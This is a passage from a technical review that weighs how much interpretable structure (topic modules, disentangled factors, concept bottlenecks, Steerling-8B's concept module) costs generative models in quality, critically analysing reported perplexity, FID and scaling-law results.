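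Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 papers that claimed better coherence for neural topic models and found that none included systematic human evaluation. They then compared latent Dirichlet allocation with two neural models, using at least 15 raters per topic. One of the neural models clearly scored best on the automatic measure. Raters more easily spotted words that didn't belong in that model's topics, but they rated the topics from latent Dirichlet allocation higher. Even with the best automatic measure, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in the human judgements.

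The human tests are also flawed, because they can underrate a coherent topic when people don't recognize its context. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", but the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the Times prints property listings.

### Topics as a memory for recurrent networks

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks. These process one word $x_t$ at a time and update a hidden state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, which is used to predict the next word. The state can in principle carry information from any earlier word, but trained networks rarely retain it over long stretches. This has little effect on grammar, which depends mainly on nearby words, but the subject of a text may depend on words several paragraphs back. A topic vector computed from word counts can supply that information without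 relying on the hidden state.

In TopicRNN, the probability of the word $i$ at position $t$ is

$$p(y_t = i) \ \propto\ \exp\big(v_i \cdot h_t + (1 - l_t)\, b_i \cdot \theta\big),$$

where $v_i$ and $b_i$ are vectors that belong to the word. The switch $l_t$ is 1 for function words such as "the", so topics affect only content words. Because the two terms add up, a person can see how much of a word's score comes from the topics. But $\theta$ has a normal distribution here, so its entries can be negative and are no longer shares of a document.

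Dieng and colleagues tested the model on articles from the Wall Street Journal. They took the results for networks without topics, and for networks that received a mixture from a separately trained topic model, from a 2012 paper by Mikolov and Zweig. The table gives test perplexities:

| Hidden units | No topics | Separate topic model | TopicRNN | TopicRNN's gain over no topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
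| 10 | 225.0 | 187.4 | 172.2 | 23% |
| 100 | 142.1 | 126.4 | 122.3 | 14% |
| 300 | 124.7 | 113.7 | 112.2 | 10% |

The gain shrinks as the network grows, which is what we would expect if the topics compensate for the network's limited memory. The generated text was still bad. A film review that TopicRNN generated contains the phrase "the acting surprisingly nothing is very good".

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Topic Compositional Neural Language Model*, let the topics change the network itself. Each topic $k$ has its own weight matrix $W_k$, and the network uses their average for the document's mixture $t$:

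$$W(t) = \sum_k t_k W_k .$$

A separate full matrix for every topic would take too much memory, so the model builds the matrices from shared factors. It was compared with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a better memory. In the larger version with 150 topics, perplexity fell from the LSTM's 58.9 to 47.7 on Associated Press news, from 66.5 to 56.1 on film reviews, and from 94.2 to 80.1 on the British National Corpus, a collection of British writing. Users could also choose a topic for the model to write a sentence about. For "horror", it wrote "the killer is a guy who isn't even a zombie".

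The comparison was uneven, so these results are weaker evidence that readable structure improves quality than they seem. The baseline used only the current sentence, while the topic vector summarised all the other sentences in the paragraph, including later ones, which are not available when a model is generating text. Wang and colleagues also list an earlier network that uses the preceding sentences but no topics. In the smaller version, it reached 54.2 on the news articles, compared with 64.1 for the baseline and 52.6 for the topic model. It therefore achieved most of the topic model's gain on news and the British National Corpus, and a little less than half of the gain on film reviews.

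### A fairer baseline

Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, retrained four topic-guided models and compared them with LSTMs of similar size that carried their hidden state through the whole document. No model could use later words at test time. One of the four was TopicRNN. Another came from *Recurrent Hierarchical Topic-Guided RNN for Language Generation* (2019) and has three layers of topics. Their perplexities were:

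| Model | News | Film reviews | British National Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, current sentence only | 65.0 | 76.8 | 112.9 |
| LSTM, all earlier words | 56.5 | 73.1 | 96.4 |
| TopicRNN | 56.6 | 73.0 | 96.8 |
| Three-layer LSTM, all earlier words | 51.9 | 66.6 | 88.8 |
| Hierarchical topic-guided network | 52.6 | 64.8 | 97.7 |

TopicRNN had almost exactly the same perplexity as its matched baseline. The hierarchical model's perplexity was 3% better on film reviews and 10% worse on the British National Corpus. The study left out Wang and colleagues' model because they had not released their code, but one of the four models in the study has a similar design.

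To find out why topics added so little, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict one model's topic mixture from the plain LSTM's hidden state. On news articles, the probe explained 62% of the variance. The LSTM had picked up much of the topic information by learning to predict words.

A topic module beside a complete neural network therefore usually reduces quality only slightly, because the network doesn't depend on it. But for the same reason, training does little to improve the topics. TopicRNN's topics had an average coherence of −0.33 on the news articles, compared with 0.125 for latent Dirichlet allocation. Coherence scores are unreliable for small differences, but this difference is large. Another of the four models failed to learn distinct topics. Only one model had topics about as coherent as those of latent Dirichlet allocation, and only on two of the four datasets.

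### Topics and transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind current large language models, can directly access every token in its context window, so it doesn't need a separate summary of distant text. Zheng, Vafa and Blei expected transformers to capture topics even better than LSTMs do. Experiments with topic labels suggest that topics add little to a transformer's predictions but can help a person steer its output.

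*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) describes transformers with 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. For some of them, 90% of the training documents began with a label giving one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". A classifier assigned the labels before training, so they are not latent topics. The labels did not noticeably lower training perplexity. On nine benchmarks, with five worked examples and no label in each prompt, the models trained with and without labels both averaged 46.7%.

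The labels were more useful for control. At each step, the program computes the logits with and without the label and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\gamma = 1.5$, the model's continuations of 50 health prompts received an average rating of 9.07 out of 10 from another language model, compared with 7.66 for those of an ordinary model steered in the same way. Stronger steering can ruin the content. With a fashion label and $\gamma = 4$, the model's output attributed Julius Caesar's assassination to too much jewellery.

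Researchers disagree about whether topic labels help training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that web addresses helped, with an average benchmark score of 56.7, and that topics written by a language model scored 56.6. But web addresses scrambled into meaningless codes also scored 56.7, so a label does not have to be readable to be useful. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels speed up training. With them, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the benchmark performance of ordinary training on 100 billion.

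Most recent work on latent topics in large models interprets models that have already been trained. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, build topics from features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a language model's internal states. They can then steer the text by pushing those states towards a topic. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) describes related methods. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) trains a topic model to match a language model's predictions, on the theory that the language model already infers hidden concepts. Neither approach requires the language model to learn to generate text through topics, so the results do not show how much that would reduce quality.

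Labels can make a model worse in particular cases even when they leave its average loss unchanged. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial languages in which five binary labels determined the grammar of each sequence. One model was given all five labels for half of its training sequences, and another was given none. When tested without labels, the two models had about the same loss. Given the first 5 tokens of a sequence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and the model trained with labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the figures were 82% and 83%. The model trained with labels had learned to identify the grammar from them, and it needed a longer prompt when they were missing.

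## What do named or separated factors cost in image generation?

Topic-guided language models lose little quality because they keep a complete neural network beside the topics. Interpretable image generators can also keep a complete network beside their interpretable variables, or they can generate the whole image from those variables. The β-VAE takes the second approach without labels and aims for one hidden variable per factor, a goal called disentanglement. Later designs use labels to fix the meaning of some variables in advance and pass everything else through an unlabelled path.

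### Separating factors without labels

Raising β above 1 can only increase a β-VAE's distortion. To test whether it also separates the factors, Higgins and colleagues used artificial images with known factors:

1. Choose a factor, such as size, and make pairs of images that agree in size but differ at random in everything else.
2. Encode both images of each pair and average the absolute differences between their hidden variables. If one variable tracks size and nothing else, its average difference is close to zero.
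3. Train a linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor the pairs had in common. Its accuracy is the disentanglement score.

On simple two-dimensional shapes, Higgins and colleagues reported a score of 99.2% at β = 4, compared with 61.6% for an ordinary VAE (β = 1). *β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) found a much smaller difference, with median scores of 95.2% at β = 4 and 81.4% at β = 1. Principal component analysis, a simple linear method, reached 89.9%. Fil and colleagues note that the original result left out the hardest factor, shape, and the worse half of the training runs. With shape included, their median at β = 4 fell to 76.6%. A convolutional network, which suits images better, raised the score to around 90%. But even high scores could mislead, because when they varied one hidden variable at a time, the resulting images generally showed only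 two of the five factors well represented.

They also measured FID on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs:

| β | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 197.8 | 132.1 |
| 1 | 171.1 | 163.5 |
| 4 | 221.1 | 204.6 |
| 10 | 266.5 | 252.9 |

Raising β from 1 to 10 increases FID by about 55% on both datasets. But even at β = 1, the ordinary VAE was much worse than a GAN from the same period, which had an FID of 29.3 on CIFAR-10. The VAE figures are rough because they come from only two training runs per setting, and they appear to describe reconstructions rather than new images. This difference matters most at low β, which gave good reconstructions but poor new images in the MNIST experiments of Alemi and colleagues.

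A higher β did not always improve disentanglement either. On MPI3D-toy, a set of rendered images of a robotics scene with seven factors, the best disentanglement score came at β = 0.1 and the next best at β = 1. Fil and colleagues suspect that a model has to reconstruct images reasonably well before it can separate their factors. If so, reconstruction and disentanglement conflict only above a certain β, which depends on the dataset.

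### Giving the factors a better decoder

In *High-Fidelity Synthesis with Disentangled Representation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) attribute the VAE's poor images to two of its features. It assumes that the hidden variables are independent, whereas real factors are often correlated, as beards and hair length are in photographs of faces. It also usually has a simple decoder that treats pixels as independent once the hidden variables are known, and so can't produce textures such as hair.

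Their own model, ID-GAN, learns the factors and the drawing separately. First they train a β-VAE and freeze its encoder $q$, which turns an image into 20 readable variables $c$. Then they train a GAN generator $G$ that receives $c$ and another 256 unlabelled variables $s$. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c \mid G(s,c))\big] .$$

The first term rewards realistic images, and the second rewards images from which the frozen encoder can recover $c$. Without the second term, the generator could ignore the readable variables and rely on the other 256.

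Lee and colleagues compared FID on three image collections:

| Model | Chairs | Cars | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 116.5 | 201.3 | 160.1 |
| β-VAE | 108.0 | 235.3 | 166.0 |
| GAN without readable variables | 24.2 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| ID-GAN with the β-VAE's variables | 25.4 | 15.0 | 4.1 |

The ordinary VAE is almost as bad as the β-VAE, and worse on chairs, so most of the β-VAE's disadvantage comes from the VAE framework and its weak decoder rather than from separating the factors. The GAN is close to a matched baseline for ID-GAN. Compared with the GAN, ID-GAN's readable variables raise FID by 5% on chairs, 2% on cars and 22% on faces, though the increase on faces is only 0.7 points.

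On simple shapes, training the encoder before the generator preserved disentanglement better than training them together. ID-GAN reused the β-VAE's encoder, so it kept the disentanglement score of 0.65 while reducing FID from 37.8 to 2.0. When Lee and colleagues trained the encoder and generator together, FID was still low, at 3.2, but the disentanglement score fell to 0.50. They attribute the drop to the GAN's discriminator, the network that tells real images from generated ones. It relies on fine detail, which pushes the encoder to represent detail instead of the main factors.

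On larger images of faces, adding the second term of ID-GAN's objective, which ties the image to the readable variables, worsened FID from 5.75 to 6.61, but without it the faces often didn't match $c$. The method had one clear failure, on shapes with a noisy background, where its FID was 12.4, compared with 3.5 for the β-VAE. The plain GAN also did badly there, at 9.7.

ID-GAN's readable variables control only some features of the image, such as the angle of the head, skin colour and hairstyle. Its other variables control expression, skin texture and the person's identity. None of the variables are named, so a person has to vary each readable one to find out what it controls.

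Newer models replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in steps. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) trains a single VAE for a range of β values, then uses a diffusion model to move from the well-separated variables of a high β to the more detailed ones of a low β. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, this method had better FID and disentanglement than two earlier diffusion models with separated factors.

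*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and reports an FID of 12.1 on CelebA, compared with 14.8 for the next best model. On MPI3D-toy, it scored 0.93 on a disentanglement measure, compared with 0.52 for the best GAN and 0.41 for the best VAE. Image quality and disentanglement have improved together. But every model in these comparisons separates factors, so the results don't show how much quality such a model still loses compared with a black box with the same backbone.

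### Concept bottlenecks in three kinds of generator

Separating factors without labels cannot guarantee that the factors mean anything to a person. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore train on images with labels such as "smiling" or "wavy hair". Their concept layer receives a vector $h$ from the earlier part of the generator. For each concept $i$ it computes a vector $w_i^+$ for the concept being present, a vector $w_i^-$ for its being absent, and a probability $\hat c_i$ that it is present. It then passes on the mixture

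$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, w_i^- .$$

If the probability of a smile is 0.2, the mixture is one fifth "smiling" and four fifths "not smiling". A user who wants a smile sets the probability to 1, and the rest of the generator generates the image from the new mixture.

No list of concepts describes a face completely, so the layer also passes on a vector $w_{k+1}$ for everything outside the $k$ named concepts. This unknown channel could carry a second copy of the smile, and then changing $\hat c_i$ might have little effect. To discourage this, Ismail and colleagues add an orthogonality loss, the average size of the cosine similarity between the unknown vector and each concept vector:

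$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\cos(w_i, w_{k+1})\big| .$$

The total loss is the generator's usual loss plus weighted terms for orthogonality and for errors in predicting the concept labels.

Orthogonal vectors can still carry the same information. Let $s$ be 1 for a smile and −1 for no smile, and suppose the concept vector is $(s, 0)$ and the unknown vector is $(0, s)$. The two are always perpendicular, yet each reveals whether the person is smiling. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also limited by concept leakage, in which a concept variable carries information beyond what its name describes.

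The position of the concept layer depends on the generator. In a VAE it is the first layer of the decoder, and in a simple GAN its output is the generator's input. In StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, it follows the network that preprocesses the random noise, so every later layer receives the concepts. A diffusion model usually has a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a compact representation and then enlarges it, and the concept layer comes after the U-Net's middle block. U-Nets also have direct connections between their two halves, so some information about the image can bypass the concept layer.

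To measure the effect on quality, Ismail and colleagues trained generators with and without the layer and kept the architecture, resolution and data processing the same:

| Generator | Images | FID without concepts | FID with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Diffusion | Faces | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| VAE | Faces | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| StyleGAN2 | Birds | 16.4 | 16.7 |

The largest increase in this matched comparison is about 2%. Differences this small could be due to chance, since Ismail and colleagues don't report how much FID varies across repeated training runs. The VAE results are also puzzling, because an FID of 8.4 would make a VAE better than StyleGAN2, while Lee and colleagues measured 160 for a VAE on the same face dataset at the same resolution. The GAN and diffusion results are therefore better evidence.

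The loss in image quality is small only if the model keeps the unknown channel. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from a GAN, FID rose to 44.1. A few named concepts do not contain enough information to draw a face, so the small differences in the table show how much quality is lost by adding concepts to a generator, not by generating images from concepts alone.

### How much control the concepts give

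Ismail and colleagues tested control by generating 1,000 images that lacked a given concept, according to a separate classifier, and switching the concept on. Steerability is the percentage of the new images in which the classifier finds it. They compared each concept model with conditional generators, which receive the labels as an extra input but have no concept layer:

| Generator | 8 face concepts: best conditional model | 8 face concepts: concept layer | 40 face concepts: best conditional model | 40 face concepts: concept layer |
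|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2% | 25.6% | 2.9% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion | 7.2% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| VAE | 5.9% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 15.5% |

The concept layer gives more control, and the GAN version's advantage grows with the number of concepts. But even that version failed about three times out of four. Its success rate ranged from 54% for "male" to 8% for an open mouth, for which a conditional GAN reached 13.5%.

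Ismail and colleagues also checked samples from the VAE version by eye. They changed the "male" and "smiling" concepts in 50 samples and judged that 87% of the images matched the settings, whereas the classifier had found success rates of only 14% and 19% for the same two concepts. Part of the gap may arise because the classifier test used only images that lacked the concept beforehand, while the visual check used random samples, some of which may already have matched the new setting.

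The concepts can also reveal mistakes in the training data. In one experiment, Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, and labelled 1,000 pictures of full cups as empty. The trained model then drew full cups when they switched on "empty", and its concept probabilities pointed to the faulty labels. An ordinary text-to-image model made the same mistake with cups but provided no similar way to trace it to the labels.

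This design requires labelled training images, and FID doesn't measure the work of labelling them. Labelling only some of the images can be enough, since a GAN with labels for about 20% of its training images was as steerable as one with labels for all of them. Madsen and colleagues use a descendant of this design in Steerling-8B.

### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Training a large image generator from scratch just to add concepts is expensive. Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, instead add concepts to a trained generator without changing its weights. They train on images the generator produces, so they need no real photographs, and other models can supply most or all of the concept labels.

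Two proposed modules link a generator's internal vector to concepts. The concept autoencoder sits in the middle of the generator. Its encoder turns the vector into concepts and an unlabelled remainder, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them, so the generator draws every image from a rebuilt vector. The concept controller has no decoder and only predicts the concepts from the vector. To add a smile, a program adjusts the vector until the controller predicts a smile, and the generator then draws the image from the adjusted vector.

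| Design | Does the image pass through the concept module? | FID of the base generator | FID with the module | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues, StyleGAN2 on faces | Yes | 9.0 | 9.1 | Whole generator, from scratch |
| Concept autoencoder | Yes | 7.66 | 9.52 | Module only |
| Concept controller | No | 7.66 | 7.65 | Module only |

The base generators differ, so FID is comparable only within each row. The autoencoder raises FID by 24%, probably because it doesn't rebuild the internal vector perfectly and the frozen generator can't adapt to the errors. The controller leaves FID unchanged because it isn't used in ordinary generation. For the same reason, it lacks the inherent interpretability of a bottleneck and is in effect a probe that also allows steering.

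Kulkarni and colleagues report that their methods train 4 to 15 times faster than the earlier concept bottleneck and improve interpretability and steerability by about 25% on average. However, they could not reproduce the earlier model's concept accuracy, so the size of the improvement depends partly on whether their version of that model was a fair one. This also affects the matched comparison above, because if the layer does not predict its concepts accurately, a nearly unchanged FID shows only that the layer does little harm to the images. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) has since applied both the original bottleneck and the controller to molecules.

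Other researchers have tried to remove the unlabelled path. *CoCo-Bot* (2025), later revised as *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), requires named concepts to represent everything relevant to the image. It uses an energy-based model, which gives low scores, or energies, to images that fit the requested concepts. Users can combine or negate concepts by combining their energies. But the model learns from the internal vectors of an existing StyleGAN2, so a generator trained without concepts still supplies much of the image quality.

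Diffusion models pose a separate problem because they run the same network many times for each image. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a concept layer inside the network is better suited to GANs, which run only once. It instead puts the concepts into the compressed representation that the model denoises, so that they are present at every step. Researchers also still use the older placement inside the network. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the middle of the U-Net with a concept module to show how an image would look if one concept were different.

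Earlier work on language models found that an interpretable feature may give little control over the output. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) starts with the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's internal vectors, removes the least useful ones, and adds a small concept bottleneck. This improved interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across image generators and models that describe images.

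### Words and regions in chest X-rays

Quality and interpretability can also conflict in a black box with no concept layer. In *Trade-Offs in Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate chest X-rays from radiologists' reports. In one version they also trained the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and in another they kept it frozen.

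Dombrowski and colleagues measured interpretability with attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the image depends on each word while the model removes the noise. If the word "edema" has a clear meaning for the model, the map for that word should be brightest where the edema is. They compared the maps with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. The location score in the table is the probability that a random point inside the box is brighter than one outside it, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

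| Measure | Text encoder trained | Text encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 61.9 | 75.5 |
| FID with features from an X-ray classifier | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Location score | 54% | 79% |
| Brightest point lies inside the box | 10% | 45% |
| Disease recognition by a classifier (84.6% on real X-rays) | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| Computing time, GPU hours | 580 | 240 |

Training the text encoder improved both FID scores but almost destroyed the link between disease words and image regions. The link was better with a frozen encoder for seven of the eight diseases. The exception was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), for which results with the trained encoder varied widely between runs.

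The difference in quality is less certain than it appears from FID. A classifier recognised the intended disease about equally well in both sets of images, and did better on the frozen version's images for six of the eight diseases. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that the trained version relies on incidental features that tend to accompany a disease.

They also conclude that this version has no semantic understanding of its prompts, which seems too strong given one of their own results. Its attention map for the marker that ends the prompt located diseases almost as well as the frozen version's did, with a contrast score of 0.68 compared with 0.72. Training had apparently moved the information about location from the disease's name to this marker, which summarises the whole prompt. This version is still harder to interpret, because one map for the whole prompt cannot show which region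 belongs to which finding.

The trade-off disappeared on everyday photographs. After 150,000 training steps on the MS-COCO dataset, the frozen version had a better FID (19.4 versus 25.0) and a slightly better location score (91.5% versus 90.1%). Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained on captions of ordinary pictures, so it already represented their vocabulary well. It was less suited to medical terms, and split "cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, into four pieces.

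## How much does a concept module cost a large language model?

Concept layers raised the FID of image generators by about 2% at most, provided that an unlabelled channel stayed open. Language models allow a sharper test because their held-out loss is measured directly on real text, and researchers can train a series of small models to see whether a concept module's effect on loss grows with model size. Madsen and colleagues did this for the design behind Steerling-8B and concluded that the module raises loss by a small, fixed amount. Their results show no sign that the increase grows with model size, but they don't establish how large it is.

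### Inside the module

Steerling-8B generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills in one position at a time, starting with its highest-confidence prediction. Each position can use context from both directions within its block and from earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues call this causal diffusion, and chose it partly because a concept usually spans several words, which such a model predicts together.

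At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Two small networks, $f$ and $g$, turn it into probabilities that each concept is present:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The list $k$ has an entry for each of 33,732 known concepts, and $u$ has one for each of 101,196 unknown concepts. Every concept also has a vector of its own, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the module adds these vectors in proportion to the probabilities:

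$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u .$$

Nearly all the known concepts are topics, such as gradient descent or state elections. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and 8 concern alignment. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so a person has at most 160 contributions to read.

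The three parts add up to $h$, so any loss of quality must come from training, either because the module uses up compute or because the extra objectives make the backbone learn a worse $h$.

### The four losses

The training text needs concept labels. Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas, which condensed tags from millions of documents into the concept library. A network with 0.6 billion parameters then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens in short chunks. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, labelling alone took about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2% of the compute for training Steerling-8B.

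Training minimises a sum of four losses with equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} .$$

The language-modelling loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the masked tokens.

The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the program first computes the probability that the concept $c$ occurs at least once among the masked tokens $t$:

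$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t} (1 - k_{c,t}) .$$

Suppose three masked tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "state elections". The chunk's probability is then $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. If the label is present, the loss for this concept is $-\ln 0.64 \approx 0.45$.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent whatever the labelled ones leave out. It is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in the labels.

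The independence loss penalises covariance between the entries of $\hat k$ and those of $\hat u$. Unlike the orthogonality loss in concept-based image generators, it penalises perpendicular vectors that carry the same information if their entries are correlated. But it detects only linear dependence. For example, if a known entry $s$ is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unknown entry equals $s^2$, the two have zero covariance, even though $s^2$ reveals whether $s$ is zero.

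The concept loss can pull the backbone away from predicting text, but the reconstruction and independence losses can't, because they update only the part of the module that handles unknown concepts. Two training procedures may also interfere with text prediction. First, the program replaces the predicted known concepts with the correct labels, every time early in training and about half the time later. Those labels describe the whole chunk, including words the model has yet to predict, so they contain hints that are missing when the model is in use. Second, the program drops the residual at random, so the output layer must predict from the concepts alone.

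### A fixed library in models of different sizes

The concept library is the same size in every model, so the module grows only in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the backbone grows with the square of that length times the number of layers. The table applies the formulas of Madsen and colleagues to several backbones. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how much a black box's loss would rise if it had less compute by the amount the module uses. The estimate is based on how fast loss fell as compute increased in Madsen and colleagues' ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time from left to right.

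| Backbone parameters | Module's share of all parameters | Module's share of compute per token | Rise in loss from the lost compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 66% | 6.6% |
| 85 million | 55% | 34% | 2.6% |
| 400 million | 26% | 16% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4% | 3% | 0.2% |

For Steerling-8B, 0.2% of the loss is about 0.005 nats per token, which is negligible. This part of the reduction in quality shrinks with scale. The estimate leaves out any harm from the concept loss and the training procedures, which only a comparison of trained models can measure.

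### Is the offset small and fixed?

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: autoregressive and causal diffusion, each with and without the module. All runs used the same text, tokenizer and optimizer. Each family had four compute budgets, and for each budget they trained four to six model sizes, giving smaller models more tokens so that the total compute stayed about the same. A parabola through the results gave the best size and the lowest loss at that budget. They then fitted power laws through the four best points,

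$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad P^*(C) = b\,C^{\alpha_P},$$

where $C$ is compute, $L^*$ the lowest loss and $P^*$ the best number of parameters. A second formula, fitted to all the runs at once, estimates the irreducible loss $L_\infty$ that would remain with unlimited parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}} .$$

The results were as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets where they reported them:

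| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Irreducible loss $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
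| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In their technical report, Madsen and colleagues describe a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, but in a shorter summary they describe "the same slope and a small constant gap" in loss. These claims conflict, because different loss exponents mean different slopes, so the gap in loss would change with scale.

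The concept models improve faster with compute than the black boxes, and the intervals for the slope $\alpha_L$ don't overlap within either pair. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the concept model's loss relative to the black box by about 2.3% in the autoregressive pair and 4.3% in the diffusion pair. At a loss of 3 nats, that is about 0.07 and 0.13 nats. If the trend continued, the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the black boxes.

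That forecast is not believable. The likely reason, according to Madsen and colleagues, is that the fixed library hurts the smallest concept models most, which raises their losses and makes the fitted line too steep. The lost compute in the previous table is part of this effect but seems too small to explain the whole difference in slope. The effect was large enough to make results at the smallest compute budget unreliable, so they started the concept families at a higher one.

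The irreducible losses are no more informative. The two autoregressive families should approach the same limit, because both have an exact loss on the same text and the residual lets a concept model produce the same logits as a black box. Yet the fits imply that the module lowers the best possible loss by 0.66 nats, which would nearly halve perplexity. The wide intervals suggest that the limit can't be estimated reliably from such small models. For diffusion models, the limit also depends on how the loss is estimated. Across four estimators applied to the same black-box diffusion models, the limit ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats and the loss exponent from −0.071 to −0.039, so the autoregressive pair is better evidence.

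The study's compute budgets also span less than two orders of magnitude, not the three that Madsen and colleagues describe. They run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations for the black boxes and from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ for the concept models. Steerling-8B extends the range to $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, but there is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the module. Pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and pretraining a matching model would have taken nearly as many.

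The simplest measure of the concept module's effect would be the difference in loss between the two members of a pair at the same compute budget. They can be compared at $10^{19}$ and $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, where both have runs. Madsen and colleagues plot those losses but don't state the difference in nats, and we can't calculate it from the exponents alone.

The claim that interpretability is a "fixed tax" goes back to Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained three sizes of each backbone with and without an earlier concept module and compared average accuracy on five benchmarks. The learning curves almost overlapped, especially for the larger models. These matched pairs are encouraging evidence, but the earlier module had no residual, and in a later ablation, leaving out the residual clearly reduced quality.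 It is unclear how to reconcile the two results.

### What the forecast tests

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling-8B. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61 nats and a simple power law predicted 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72. Since Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the sweep, an error of 0.11 nats is a good result for planning a training run.

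The forecast's accuracy is weak evidence of how much the module hurts performance, because every model has one. The forecast would have been just as accurate if the module had made all of them worse in the same way. Its error could also be larger than the unstated offset, as 0.11 nats raises perplexity by about 12%.

### Do the concepts improve with scale?

If larger models used their concepts less, the same drop in quality would yield less and less interpretability as models grew. To check this, Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures: the concept loss on held-out text, the independence loss on the same text, concept contribution (the share of the logits that comes from concepts), and alignment (the 1-to-5 rating of how well the concepts' names fit).

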